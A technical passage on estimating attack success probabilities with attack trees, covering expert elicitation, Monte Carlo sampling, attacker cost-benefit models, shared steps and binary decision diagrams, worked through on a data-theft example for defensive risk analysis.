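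A collection that contains only completed thefts can't provide a success rate, because every attacker in it passed every stage and each stage would get a probability of 1. Such collections often report the share of intrusions that began with each method of entry, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 intrusions began with an email and 40 with a public service. If attackers had tried email 600 times and public services 80 times, email would be the more common way in but would have worked in only 10% of attempts, compared with 50% for public services.

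### Asking experts

When no suitable data exist, analysts ask experts for estimates. Informal meetings work poorly for this because people tend to move towards the first number named or the one given by the most senior person. Structured elicitation aims to get a separate judgement from each expert while still letting them learn from one another.

The IDEA protocol, which grew out of work on ecology and biosecurity, is a common method for getting estimates from experts. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and any background material, and each gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. They try to find misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the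 facilitator combines these.

For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally says how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes before the best guess helps keep experts from fixing on one number and adding a little on either side.

Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the facilitator rescales the ranges to a common one. Suppose an expert gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 with a best guess of 0.4, and is 60% confident in the range. To convert it to an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 0.13 to 0.53.

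The facilitator usually averages the answers, giving each expert equal weight. The choice of average can affect the result more than the discussion does. If five best guesses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0.2. Before choosing between them, the facilitator should find out whether the fifth expert misread the question or knows of a weakness that the others missed.

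Averaging the ends of the ranges can also hide a disagreement. If one expert gives 0.1 to 0.2 and another gives 0.6 to 0.7, the average range is 0.35 to 0.45, which neither of them believes. It is better to turn each expert's answer into a distribution and draw half the samples from each. The combined distribution then has two peaks, which make the disagreement visible.

Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow. Their 80% ranges should contain the truth about 80% of the time, but in tests they often do so far less. Much less is known about how well security experts estimate the success of particular attack steps, which is a serious gap in any model that depends on those estimates. The estimates may be poor because security experts get little feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a security expert who gives an attacker a 30% chance of success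 seldom learns how 100 similar attempts turned out. A facilitator can check calibration by adding questions with known answers. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth for only 10 of 20 such questions, the expert's other ranges are probably too narrow as well.

### Wording the question

The elicitor has to ask for the conditional stage probability, because that is what the calculation multiplies. A bad question for the running example would be:

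> How likely is it that attackers can gain higher privileges?

One expert may take this to mean all attempts, including those that never get into the network, and give the marginal probability of 0.22. Using that in place of 0.5 would count the failed entries twice. Another expert may read the word "can" as a question about whether the step is possible for anyone, and answer 0.95. A better question would be:

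> Imagine 100 attempts in which two experienced criminals, using publicly available tools, have already got into the network of a 500-person company that monitors it during office hours. In how many would they gain administrator rights on at least one server within 30 days of their first email or probe, before the company cuts off their access?

This version specifies the attacker, the target, the completed stages, and an observable end to the step. Asking for a number out of 100 attempts also reminds experts to think about failures. The question should also list anything else the attacker would have gained by this point. Wang and colleagues note that an exploit may be easier the second time because the attacker already has the tools and experience. An expert who pictures an attacker starting from nothing would miss this.

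The elicitor should tell the experts which defences are in place. If one expert assumes that the company watches its network at night and another does not, the elicitor will average the answers to two different questions.

### Fitting the leaves to data on the whole attack

Sometimes the best data are for a node higher up the tree. An insurer may know how often attackers who get into a network steal data, but not how often they complete each of the three steps after entry. If 15 in 100 steal data, the probabilities of those steps must multiply to 0.15. If an analyst's estimates multiply to 0.4, at least one of them is too high.

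Buldas and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general method. They treat the tree as a set of equations that relate each node to its children. These equations are "hard" constraints, which must hold exactly. Historical figures and expert beliefs are "soft" constraints, which a solution may break if they conflict. A belief can be a comparison, such as "criminals copy cards more often than they physically take them", so an expert can contribute without naming a number. Software then searches for values that satisfy all the equations and as many of the soft constraints as possible.

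Buldas and colleagues tried the method on a tree of fraud at cash machines. To succeed, a criminal must get access to the machine and then carry out the fraud, which can take several forms. An industry report recorded 83 cases in Lisbon from 2010 to 2015. The city had 300 machines, so the rate was 83/(300 × 6) = 0.0461 cases per machine per year. They warn that their figures are for illustration and may not be accurate.

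Buldas and colleagues had historical figures that conflicted with the belief that two types of fraud, trapping a customer's card and trapping the cash, were equally common. The figures were 0.0094 for cards and 0.0150 for cash. One of their two programs, a logic solver, found the two figures and the belief incompatible and dropped the figure for cash. The other, an optimizer, changed the figures as little as it could, to 0.0113 for cards and 0.0131 for cash. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that neither program could determine which of the three statements was wrong.

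The results also show how little one total can say about the steps below it:

| Constraints and program | Get access | Carry out the fraud | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical data only, logic solver | 0.0068 | 0.67 | 0.0046 |
| Beliefs added, logic solver | 0.0093 | 0.49 | 0.0046 |
| Beliefs added, optimizer | 0.0184 | 0.25 | 0.0046 |

All three solutions agree on the probability of the whole attack, but the probability of carrying out the fraud ranges from 0.25 to 0.67. In the first solution, the solver assigned 0.5 to several leaves it had no information on, including the theft of a card. Adding the beliefs cut the value for stealing a card to 0.0078. Part of the gap between the programs arises because the solver combines alternatives as p + q − pq, while the optimizer adds them.

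The programs used a total of 0.0046, which looks ten times too small, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The paper's text derives 0.0461, and the recorded rates for the four types of fraud add up to a similar figure, 0.0454.

More seriously, these rates measure reported cases per machine per year, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. They would double if criminals tried twice as often with the same skill. They also include only cases in which criminals had already gained access to a machine, yet the tree multiplies them by the chance of access again. The method is still useful for finding contradictions, provided every input measures the same kind of probability.

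### Ranges instead of single numbers

Five successes in ten tests and 50 in 100 both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the second result is much stronger evidence. A beta distribution records the difference. It spreads belief over the values between 0 and 1, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape:

- mean = a/(a + b)
- most likely value = (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), if a and b are both greater than 1

If an analyst initially treats every probability as equally plausible and then observes s successes and f failures, the resulting distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Five successes in ten tests give Beta(6, 6), which puts 90% of the belief between 0.27 and 0.73. Fifty in 100 give Beta(51, 51), with a 90% range of 0.42 to 0.58. Ten successes in ten tests give Beta(11, 1), whose mean is 0.92, so the analyst doesn't have to claim that the step never fails. For an expert's estimate, software can choose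 the values of a and b in Beta(a, b) that most closely match the expert's best guess and range.

Monte Carlo sampling carries these ranges through to the total. The computer draws one value at random from each step's distribution, combines the values as the tree requires, and stores the result. After it has done this 10,000 times, the stored results show how uncertain the total is. Suppose the analyst has the following distributions for the three steps after entry in the running example:

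| Step | Distribution | Most likely value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain higher privileges | Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reach the server | Beta(6, 4) | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Remove the data unstopped | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the computer draws the three values independently, their product has a mean of 0.15 and a 90% range of about 0.04 to 0.30. An analyst who reported only "15%" would hide how uncertain that estimate is.

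The most likely overall probability is about 0.11, although the most likely values of the steps multiply to 0.16. It is lower because one low value is enough to make the product low, so low products are more common than the best guesses suggest. A few high products raise the mean.

The mean is the figure to use for the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If uncertainty about one step is unrelated to uncertainty about the others, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, here 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Multiplying the experts' most likely values instead can give a very inaccurate estimate when the steps are hard and the ranges lopsided. For example, if each of three steps has the distribution Beta(2, 10), the most likely value for each is 0.1, and these multiply to 0.001. But the mean of each is 1/6, so the mean of the product is 1/216, or about 0.0046. Using the most likely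 values would therefore underestimate the attacker's chance by a factor of more than four.

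## Combining steps and alternative routes

In the running example, the three steps after entry all succeed with probability 0.15. The attacker can enter through the deceptive email or the unpatched public service. Depending on how the attacker uses these two routes, the probability that the whole attack succeeds can be 0.066, 0.045 or 0.0375, even with the same leaf values.

### The rules for independent steps

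At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the children's probabilities. If the attacker tries every child of an OR node, the node fails only when all of them fail. The analyst therefore multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1:

- AND node: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR node: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the running example, the OR rule gives an entry probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.44 × 0.15 = 0.066.

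If two independent methods of entry have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that at least one would work is 0.44. Adding them gives 0.5 because the sum counts twice the 6 attempts in 100 in which both would work. The error is negligible for rare events, since 0.01 and 0.02 combine to 0.0298 and add up to 0.03. But six alternatives with a probability of 0.2 each add up to an impossible 1.2, when the correct figure is 0.74.

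The probabilities of the later steps are already conditional on the earlier ones, so only the OR rule requires independence here. The 0.2 probability for the public service must also hold when the email has failed, which is doubtful if a careless company neglects both staff training and patching.

The later steps must also be equally hard whichever way the attacker got in. Suppose the chance of gaining higher privileges is 0.5 after entry by email but only 0.3 after entry through the public service. If the attacker tries the service only when the email fails, the total chance of success is (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3) × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.058.

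### Three readings of an OR node

An OR node does not show whether the attacker will try both of its children.

| What the attacker does | Entry | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tries both if necessary | 0.44 | 0.066 |
| Tries only the better one | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Picks one at random | (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The figure of 0.066 applies to an attacker who has the time and money to try both methods, and whose failure with one doesn't lead the company to block the other. It suits the two criminals specified earlier, who have 30 days and $50,000. It is also the highest of the three figures, so it can be used as an upper limit.

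The figure of 0.045 applies to an attacker who gets only one try, perhaps because the money runs out or because a failed attempt would alert the company. The attacker must also know which method is better, which may be hard to judge because outsiders can't see how carefully the staff read their email.

*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) treats the probability of the most likely attack and the total attack probability as separate measures. In its example, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by intercepting transactions and breaking weak encryption, with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The most likely attack therefore has probability 0.07, while the OR rule gives 0.079 for a thief who tries both. The two measures differ little here because stealing the notebook is much more likely to succeed than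 the other route. In the running example, the routes' probabilities are closer, and trying both raises the total by almost half.

The figure of 0.0375 applies to an attacker who cannot tell the methods apart, or to an average over many attackers if half use each method. Attackers rarely split evenly. If 80% choose email, the entry probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the total probability is 0.042.

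The shares could come from records of past attacks. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) calculate how often attackers in campaigns recorded by MITRE used each technique for each tactic, and put these frequencies into attack trees. They acknowledge that their framework cannot distinguish success rates, because MITRE does not record them. The frequencies are therefore reasonable weights for the attacker's choice at an OR node, but they do not measure the probability that the step at each leaf succeeds.

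Sometimes the attacker doesn't make the choice. *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, by Horne, Mauw and Tiu, gives the example of an attacker trying to take a database offline. Disrupting the network causes 20 seconds of downtime, shutting down a master node causes 100, and shutting down a data node causes 2. If the company has made the nodes indistinguishable, Horne and colleagues assume that an attacker who targets a node causes only 2 seconds of downtime. The attacker therefore does best by disrupting the network, and the greatest damage falls from 100 seconds to 20.

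This assumption favors the defender. If half of the nodes were masters, an attacker who hit a node at random would cause 51 seconds of downtime on average. Horne and colleagues accept that probabilities could give more precise results but prefer a method that does not require the data. In the running example, their assumption would leave the attacker with the worse entry and a total of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which would be a poor upper limit.

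### Attackers who weigh cost against gain

The likeliest route to succeed may also be the most expensive, and an attacker who wants money will compare the two. Twelve years before the study of cash-machine fraud, Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, proposed a model of this comparison. Their attacker makes an attempt only if its expected outcome is positive:

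outcome = p × (gain − π₊) − (1 − p) × π₋ − cost

Here p is the probability of success, π₊ is the expected penalty after a success, and π₋ is the expected penalty after a failure. Each expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. In one of their examples, an attack costs $14,000, succeeds with probability 0.1 and brings in $150,000 if it succeeds. The expected penalty is $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The outcome is 0.1 × $148,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 − $14,000 = −$100, so a rational attacker would not try it.

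At an AND node in an attack tree, costs are added and probabilities are multiplied. At an OR node, the attacker picks the child with the highest outcome. Buldas and colleagues apply this to a competitor who wants to steal a software company's code and sell a product based on it for a gain of $6 million. They simplified the example from an analysis of a real company and changed all the figures.

| Way to steal the code | Cost | Probability | Outcome |
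|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 0.09 | −$561,000 |
| Attack the network | $11,000 | 0.0027 | $4,289 |
| Break into the building | $101,000 | 0.45 | $2,489,000 |

The competitor chooses the break-in. Turning the code into a product costs another $1 million and succeeds with probability 0.9, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.405 and has an outcome of $319,000.

Buldas and colleagues then compare two security packages. A $2 million package that halves the burglar's chance of success lowers the outcome to −$896,000. A $1 million package that doubles the expected penalties leaves it at $219,000. They recommend the $2 million package because only it makes the attack unprofitable.

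With that package, an attempt would still succeed with probability 0.2025. The package protects the company mainly by making an attempt unprofitable, and this depends on knowing what the code is worth to the attacker. With the same costs and penalties, a competitor who could earn more than about $10.4 million from the code would still attack. The model is also of little use against an attacker who doesn't care about money.

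Buldas and colleagues compare the children of an OR node as if each one earned the attacker the full gain, although the attacker may still fail at later steps. They also point out that the child that scores best in this comparison may therefore not belong to the best attack.

### Choosing the best set of steps

An attacker may also gain by paying for several alternatives at once. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, let the attacker consider every set of steps that is sufficient to reach the goal, including sets with spare alternatives, and choose the one with the best outcome:

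outcome(S) = p(S) × gain − sum of the expenses of all steps in S

A step's expenses are its cost plus its expected penalties. p(S) is the probability that enough of the steps in S succeed to complete the attack. For an attack tree without shared steps, the AND and OR rules give p(S) if the analyst sets the success probability of every step outside S to zero.

In the running example, suppose the records are worth $200,000 to the attacker. The email campaign costs $5,000, attacking the public service $500, gaining higher privileges $2,000, reaching the server $1,000, and removing the data $2,000. The last three steps appear in every set.

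| Entry steps in the set | Probability | Expected gain | Expenses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.045 | $9,000 | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| Public service | 0.030 | $6,000 | $5,500 | $500 |
| Both | 0.066 | $13,200 | $10,500 | $2,700 |

The attacker should prepare both entries. The 2006 method would calculate 0.3 × $200,000 − $5,000 = $55,000 for the email and $39,500 for the public service. It would therefore select the email, which gives an outcome of −$1,000 for the whole attack. The company would conclude that no rational attacker will come, even though two of the three sets are profitable.

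Jürgenson and Willemson give a similar example in which the attacker needs C and either A or B. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and has expenses of 1,100, and the gain is 10,000. Using only A and C gives an outcome of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B raises the probability of success to 0.768 and the outcome to 4,380.

They also show that the older method can give different answers for equivalent trees. One tree requires either A or both B and C, and its equivalent requires both "A or B" and "A or C". The older method gives an outcome of 8,000 for the first tree and 6,100 for the second, because in the second it counts A's cost twice and multiplies by A's probability twice. (The paper prints A's probability as 0.1, but these outcomes require 0.9.) The exact method gives both trees the same outcome because it depends only on which sets of steps are sufficient.

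On 500 randomly generated trees, the older method found the best set of steps only 17.4% of the time. It would probably fail less often on real attacks. The random trees had gains of up to a million but costs and penalties below a thousand per step, so spare alternatives were nearly always worth paying for.

An attacker may also have a fixed budget. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) examines what the greatest expected damage is for a given budget, if the attacker pays for every step whether or not it works. The same question applies to the probability of success. In the running example, an attacker can reach a probability of 0.030 with $6,000, 0.045 with $10,000, and 0.066 with $10,500. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) uses the term Pareto front for such a list, in which each option costs more than the one before and succeeds more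 often.

All these models assign each step a single probability, however much the attacker spends on it. *Calculating adversarial risk from attack trees* instead makes the probability of success a function of the attacker's investment. This is more realistic for a step such as the email campaign described earlier, in which 50 messages had an 18% chance of letting the attacker in. Sending 200 would raise the chance to 55%.

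### Trying steps one at a time

The exact-outcome model charges the attacker for the email campaign even when the public service has already worked. A sensible attacker would try one and pay for the other only if necessary. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, therefore let the attacker fix an order in advance, skip any step that can no longer affect the result, and stop once the goal is certain or out of reach. The outcome becomes:

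outcome = p × gain − (q₁ × expenses₁ + q₂ × expenses₂ + … + qₙ × expensesₙ)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the attacker actually tries step i. In the running example, an attacker who starts with the public service has these expected expenses:

| Step | Chance of trying it | Expenses if tried | Expected expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| Email | 0.8 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
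| Gain higher privileges | 0.44 | $2,000 | $880 |
| Reach the server | 0.22 | $1,000 | $220 |
| Remove the data | 0.132 | $2,000 | $264 |

They add up to $5,864, so the outcome is $13,200 − $5,864 = $7,336. Starting with the email gives $6,486. For two alternatives like these, the attacker should start with the one that has the higher probability of success per dollar, which here is the public service, even though the email is more likely to work.

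The success probability is 0.066 in either order. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that, for any given set of steps, working in sequence leaves the probability unchanged and can only reduce the expenses. An analyst who knows which steps the attacker will use therefore doesn't need the serial model to calculate the chance of success.

Lower expenses can still change which steps the attacker uses. If the records were worth only $100,000, every set of steps in the exact-outcome model would lose money. An attacker who works in sequence could still expect to make $1,880 by trying the public service and stopping if it failed. At these prices, the attack becomes profitable when the records are worth about $37,000, and adding the email becomes worthwhile above about $132,000. An attempt's probability of success is 0.030 between those two values and 0.066 above the higher one, so it depends partly on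 the value of the records.

Expected expenses also differ from the money the attacker must have available. The serial attacker spends $5,864 on average but needs $10,500 if the attack on the public service fails and the email works. An analyst who sets a budget has to say whether it limits expected expenses or the money available.

The serial attacker cannot change the order of the steps during the attack, but can always try the others after failing at one. Jürgenson and Willemson recognize that a real attacker might be in jail after a failed step.

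### The cost of the calculation

The AND and OR rules need only one quick pass through a tree without shared steps. Finding the best set of steps is much harder because n steps have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 steps and a billion for 30. Jürgenson and Willemson's 2008 program could not handle trees with many more than 20 leaves.

In a later paper, *On Fast and Approximate Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson reduced the growth in running time to about 1.71ⁿ by abandoning hopeless subsets early. If the curve they fitted to their tests continues to hold, a tree with 30 leaves would take about a minute and a half, one with 40 five hours, and one with 50 nearly seven weeks.

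They therefore also wrote a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. It works as follows:

1. The program creates a group of random sets, each sufficient to reach the goal.
2. It combines every pair of sets, taking each step's status from one parent or the other at random.
3. It makes random changes to about a tenth of the new sets.
4. It discards sets that are no longer sufficient and keeps those with the best outcomes.
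5. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

The algorithm found the true best outcome for 89% of trees with up to 29 leaves, in about two seconds or less, when the group size and the number of rounds were both set to twice the number of leaves. Trees with 70 to 80 leaves took one or two minutes, but the exact method is too slow to check the algorithm's accuracy on trees of that size.

When the algorithm misses the best set, it underestimates the attacker's outcome. A positive outcome therefore shows that the model contains a profitable attack, but one may still exist when the outcome is negative. Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge that an upper bound would be more useful. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a framework by Buldas and Stepanenko that provides an upper bound for attackers who can choose each step freely based on what has happened so far.

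In the serial model, the attacker must also choose the order of the steps. Calculating the outcome of one order is quick, taking time proportional to n² at worst for n steps, but ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders. *Optimal Adversary Behavior for the Serial Model of Financial Attack Trees* (Niitsoo, 2010) shows that the best expected gain can be calculated in linear time if the attacker considers the steps in a goal-oriented way.

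### What a missing route does to the total

Suppose the tree in the running example omits a route. An attacker could bribe an employee who already has access to the records, and this would succeed with probability 0.2, independently of everything else. The attack now fails only if both the listed routes and the bribe fail:

1 − (1 − 0.066) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.253

The true probability is almost four times the estimate, even though every leaf value in the tree was correct.

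The missing route has such a large effect because it bypasses all the later steps. If the analyst had instead overlooked a third way into the network, also with a probability of 0.2, adding it would raise the chance of entry from 0.44 to 0.552 and the total from 0.066 to 0.083. Analysts should therefore look hardest for routes that join the tree near the top.

Small omissions can add up to the same error. Adding ten missing routes that each reach the goal with probability 0.02 would raise the total to 0.237 if they were independent and the attacker could try them all. An analyst might reasonably leave out any one of them as too unlikely to matter.

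A tree that omits routes gives a lower limit on the probability of success, provided its step values are correct and the attacker tries every route or picks the best. Budde and Stoelinga note that in a tree where order doesn't matter, adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail. Extra routes therefore cannot reduce the attacker's chance. Because 0.066 is a lower limit, a company cannot use it to show that its risk is below 10%.

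There are two exceptions. If the attacker picks a route at random, adding one with a below-average chance of success lowers the total. If the analyst leaves out a step the attacker must complete, the estimate is too high. For example, if the records are encrypted and the attacker can obtain the key with probability 0.4, the total falls from 0.066 to 0.026. This error may offset a missing route, but only by chance.

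Schneier's "unknown attack" leaf is useful here if the analyst gives it a range of probabilities. If the leaf sits directly below the goal and its probability is between 0 and 0.2, the total probability of success is between 0.066 and 0.253. This range reflects the possibility of missing routes, although its upper end is still a guess.

### Which leaf moves the total most

A sensitivity check changes one leaf at a time and recalculates the total, in the simplest version by setting the leaf to 1 and then to 0. The total is 0.15 when the email always works and 0.03 when it never does, a difference of 0.12. The difference is 0.105 for the public service, 0.11 for reaching the server, and 0.132 each for gaining privileges and removing the data. Raising any of these leaves by 0.01 therefore adds between 0.001 and 0.0013 to the total, so the analyst has little reason to study one leaf before another.

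A more useful check is to vary each leaf's probability across the values the analyst considers plausible. For the three later steps, the ranges below are the 90% ranges of the beta distributions given earlier. The other ranges are invented.

| Leaf | Plausible range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data unstopped | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.025 to 0.107 |
| Reach the server | 0.34 to 0.83 | 0.037 to 0.091 |
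| Gain higher privileges | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.042 to 0.090 |
| Unpatched public service | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.050 to 0.098 |
| Deceptive email | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.054 to 0.078 |
| Unlisted route to the goal | 0 to 0.2 | 0.066 to 0.253 |

Of the listed steps, removing the data adds the most uncertainty to the total. Its best estimate is 0.5, the same as for gaining higher privileges, and a change of 0.01 in either estimate changes the total by the same amount, but the analyst has less evidence about removing the data. Testing whether the company notices large transfers would therefore narrow the estimate of the total more than another test of privileges.

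Changing one leaf at a time doesn't show the effect of several being wrong together. If all five listed leaves were at the low ends of their ranges, the total would be 0.005, and at the high ends it would be 0.32. Neither extreme is likely, and Monte Carlo sampling represents the combined uncertainty better.

A company deciding what to fix needs a different check, one that measures how far each defence would lower the total. Halving the probability of any of the three later steps halves the total to 0.033. Halving the email's probability lowers it only to 0.048, because the attacker can still use the public service. Halving the public service's probability lowers it to 0.056. If the bribe is also possible, halving the probability of one of the later steps lowers the true total only from 0.253 to 0.226.

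## Handling steps that succeed or fail together

The AND and OR rules work on a whole tree only if the branches are independent, and often they are not. Two branches may contain the same step, which then works for both or for neither. Different steps may also be more likely to succeed for a common reason, such as the attacker's skill or the absence of the company's monitoring team. An analyst can find a shared step by reading the tree, but a common cause usually doesn't appear there.

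### Shared steps

Suppose an attacker must first get a foothold in a network, S, and can then reach the goal by either of two methods, X or Y. The probabilities are 0.5 for S, 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. The attack succeeds only if S succeeds and at least one of X and Y does, so its probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.38. An analyst who instead draws two routes, "S and X" and "S and Y", gets 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and the OR rule combines them into 0.44. This is too high because the calculation counts S as two separate chances, as in the flattened version of the running example's tree.

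Working up the tree can also give an estimate that is too low. Suppose the attacker has to open two systems. A stolen administrator password, S, opens both, while X opens only the first system and Y only the second, so the tree is "(S or X) and (S or Y)". If S, X and Y succeed independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker has a 0.8 chance of opening the first system and a 0.7 chance of opening the second. Multiplying these gives 0.56, which wrongly treats one password theft as two independent events. The attacker gets the password half the time and otherwise needs both X and Y, so the correct value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62.

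In both trees, sharing S makes the two branches tend to succeed or fail together. This raises the chance that both work and lowers the chance that at least one does. Assuming independence therefore gives too low a value at an AND node and too high a value at an OR node. A large tree can contain both errors, so an analyst can't assume that the final estimate is at least as high as the true probability of a successful attack.

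The error from treating routes that share a step as independent can grow with the number of routes. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which an attacker must complete one exploit and can then use any of five others. Each of the six works with probability 0.5. The attacker's chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48, but treating the five routes as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. With more alternatives, the second figure would approach 1, while the true value could never exceed 0.5 because every route needs the first exploit.

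Sometimes the analyst can redraw the tree so that each step appears only once. The two trees above become "S and (X or Y)" and "S or (X and Y)", and the ordinary rules then give 0.38 and 0.62. Other trees cannot be redrawn this way. Suppose a payment needs approval from any two of three managers, A, B and C, and the attacker can deceive each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The routes are A and B, A and C, and B and C, and no arrangement of AND and OR nodes uses each manager only once. The true probability of deceiving at least two managers is 0.5, but combining the three routes as if they were independent gives 0.58.

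### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram solves this problem by asking about each step in turn. It is a flow chart in which every point asks whether one leaf step succeeds, with one arrow for yes and one for no. Every path ends at 1, where the attack succeeds, or at 0, where it fails. For "(S or X) and (S or Y)", an analyst can build the diagram as follows:

1. Choose an order for the steps, such as S, X, Y.
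2. Ask about S. If it succeeds, the whole attack succeeds, so this arrow leads to 1. If it fails, the attacker still needs "X and Y".
3. After a failure of S, ask about X. If X fails, the arrow leads to 0. If it succeeds, the attacker still needs Y.
4. Ask about Y. Success leads to 1 and failure to 0.
5. Remove any question whose answer makes no difference, and merge points that ask the same question and lead to the same places.

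The calculation then starts at the bottom of the diagram and uses one rule at every point:

value = p × (value after success) + (1 − p) × (value after failure)

- Y: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4
- X: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24
- S: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62

This gives the correct total because no path includes the same step twice, and no two paths can happen in the same attempt, so adding their probabilities counts nothing twice. The method also works for the three managers. If the attacker deceives A, deceiving B or C is enough, which has probability 0.75. If not, the attacker must deceive both B and C, which has probability 0.25. The total is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

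Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also use these diagrams for other measures, such as the cost of the cheapest attack. In their example, which has the same shape as the password tree, the shared step costs 2 and the other two cost 3 and 4. Working up the tree gives a minimum cost of 4 because it counts the shared step twice. The diagram gives the correct minimum, 2.

The general algorithm computes the probability of the most likely single attack, because the total probability doesn't fit its framework. An analyst who wants the total can use the same diagram with the rule above, which weights the failure branch by 1 − p.

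### How hard the calculation is

A computer needs to visit each point of the diagram only once, so the calculation is fast if the diagram is small. Its size depends on the order of the questions. For an attack with ten routes of two steps each and no shared steps, the diagram has 20 questions if both steps of one route come before those of the next, but 2,046 if the first steps of all the routes come before all the second steps. Finding the best order is a hard problem, but rules of thumb often find a good one. For some trees, the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of leaf steps.

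No method is likely to avoid this problem entirely. Budde and Stoelinga proved in 2021 that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for this could also be used to decide quickly whether a logical formula can be true, which is a famous hard problem. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

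Calculating the exact total probability is at least as hard as finding the size of the smallest attack. Suppose every leaf step has the same tiny probability, such as one in a trillion. The total is then roughly that probability squared if the smallest attack has two steps, and cubed if it has three. A fast way to calculate the total would therefore also give the size of the smallest attack.

These results describe the worst case, and many real trees are easier to analyze. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that if part of a tree connects to the rest only at its top, an analyst can calculate that part separately and then treat it as a single leaf. Some measures need no diagram. For example, calculating the minimum skill needed for an attack uses only minimums and maximums, so counting a step twice doesn't change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues leave open how to efficiently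 handle trees that have both shared steps and sequential AND nodes.

Monte Carlo sampling is a simpler way to approximate the total. In each trial, the computer decides once whether each leaf step succeeds, uses that result everywhere the step appears, and checks whether the attacker reaches the goal. With 10,000 trials of the foothold example, the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the true 0.38. Sampling works poorly for attacks that rarely succeed. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the same number of trials will produce about one success.

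### Attacker skill as a common cause

Suppose an attack has four stages. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage with probability 0.9, and the other half pass each with probability 0.1. For any one attacker, the stages are independent. Each stage has a marginal success probability of 0.5, which is what a trial would measure if it started a random sample of attackers at that stage. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities gives 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

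The true value is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2 = 0.328, more than five times as high. The product of the averages describes an attacker of medium skill, and there are none in this population. Following 20,000 attempts through the stages shows what happens:

| Stage | Skilled attackers who pass | Unskilled attackers who pass | Total | Conditional stage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000/20,000 = 0.5 |
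| 2 | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 | 8,200/10,000 = 0.82 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 10 | 7,300 | 7,300/8,200 = 0.890 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1 | 6,562 | 6,562/7,300 = 0.899 |

The four conditional stage probabilities multiply to 0.328, the correct probability that the whole attack succeeds. These probabilities rise from stage to stage even though the later stages are no easier, because each stage removes mostly unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers make up half of those who start, 90% of those who pass the first stage, and 99% of those who pass the second.

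An analyst doesn't need to model attacker skill separately in a single chain if they have good estimates of each stage's probability of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. But an expert asked about the fourth stage may picture a typical attacker and answer 0.5, when nearly all attackers who reach that stage would pass it.

The conditional probabilities are correct only for the mix of attackers they came from. If skilled attackers made up 10% of attackers instead of half, the first stage would have a probability of 0.18 and the whole attack 0.066. An analyst who updated only the first stage and kept the other three conditional probabilities would get 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.890 × 0.899 = 0.118, almost twice the true figure.

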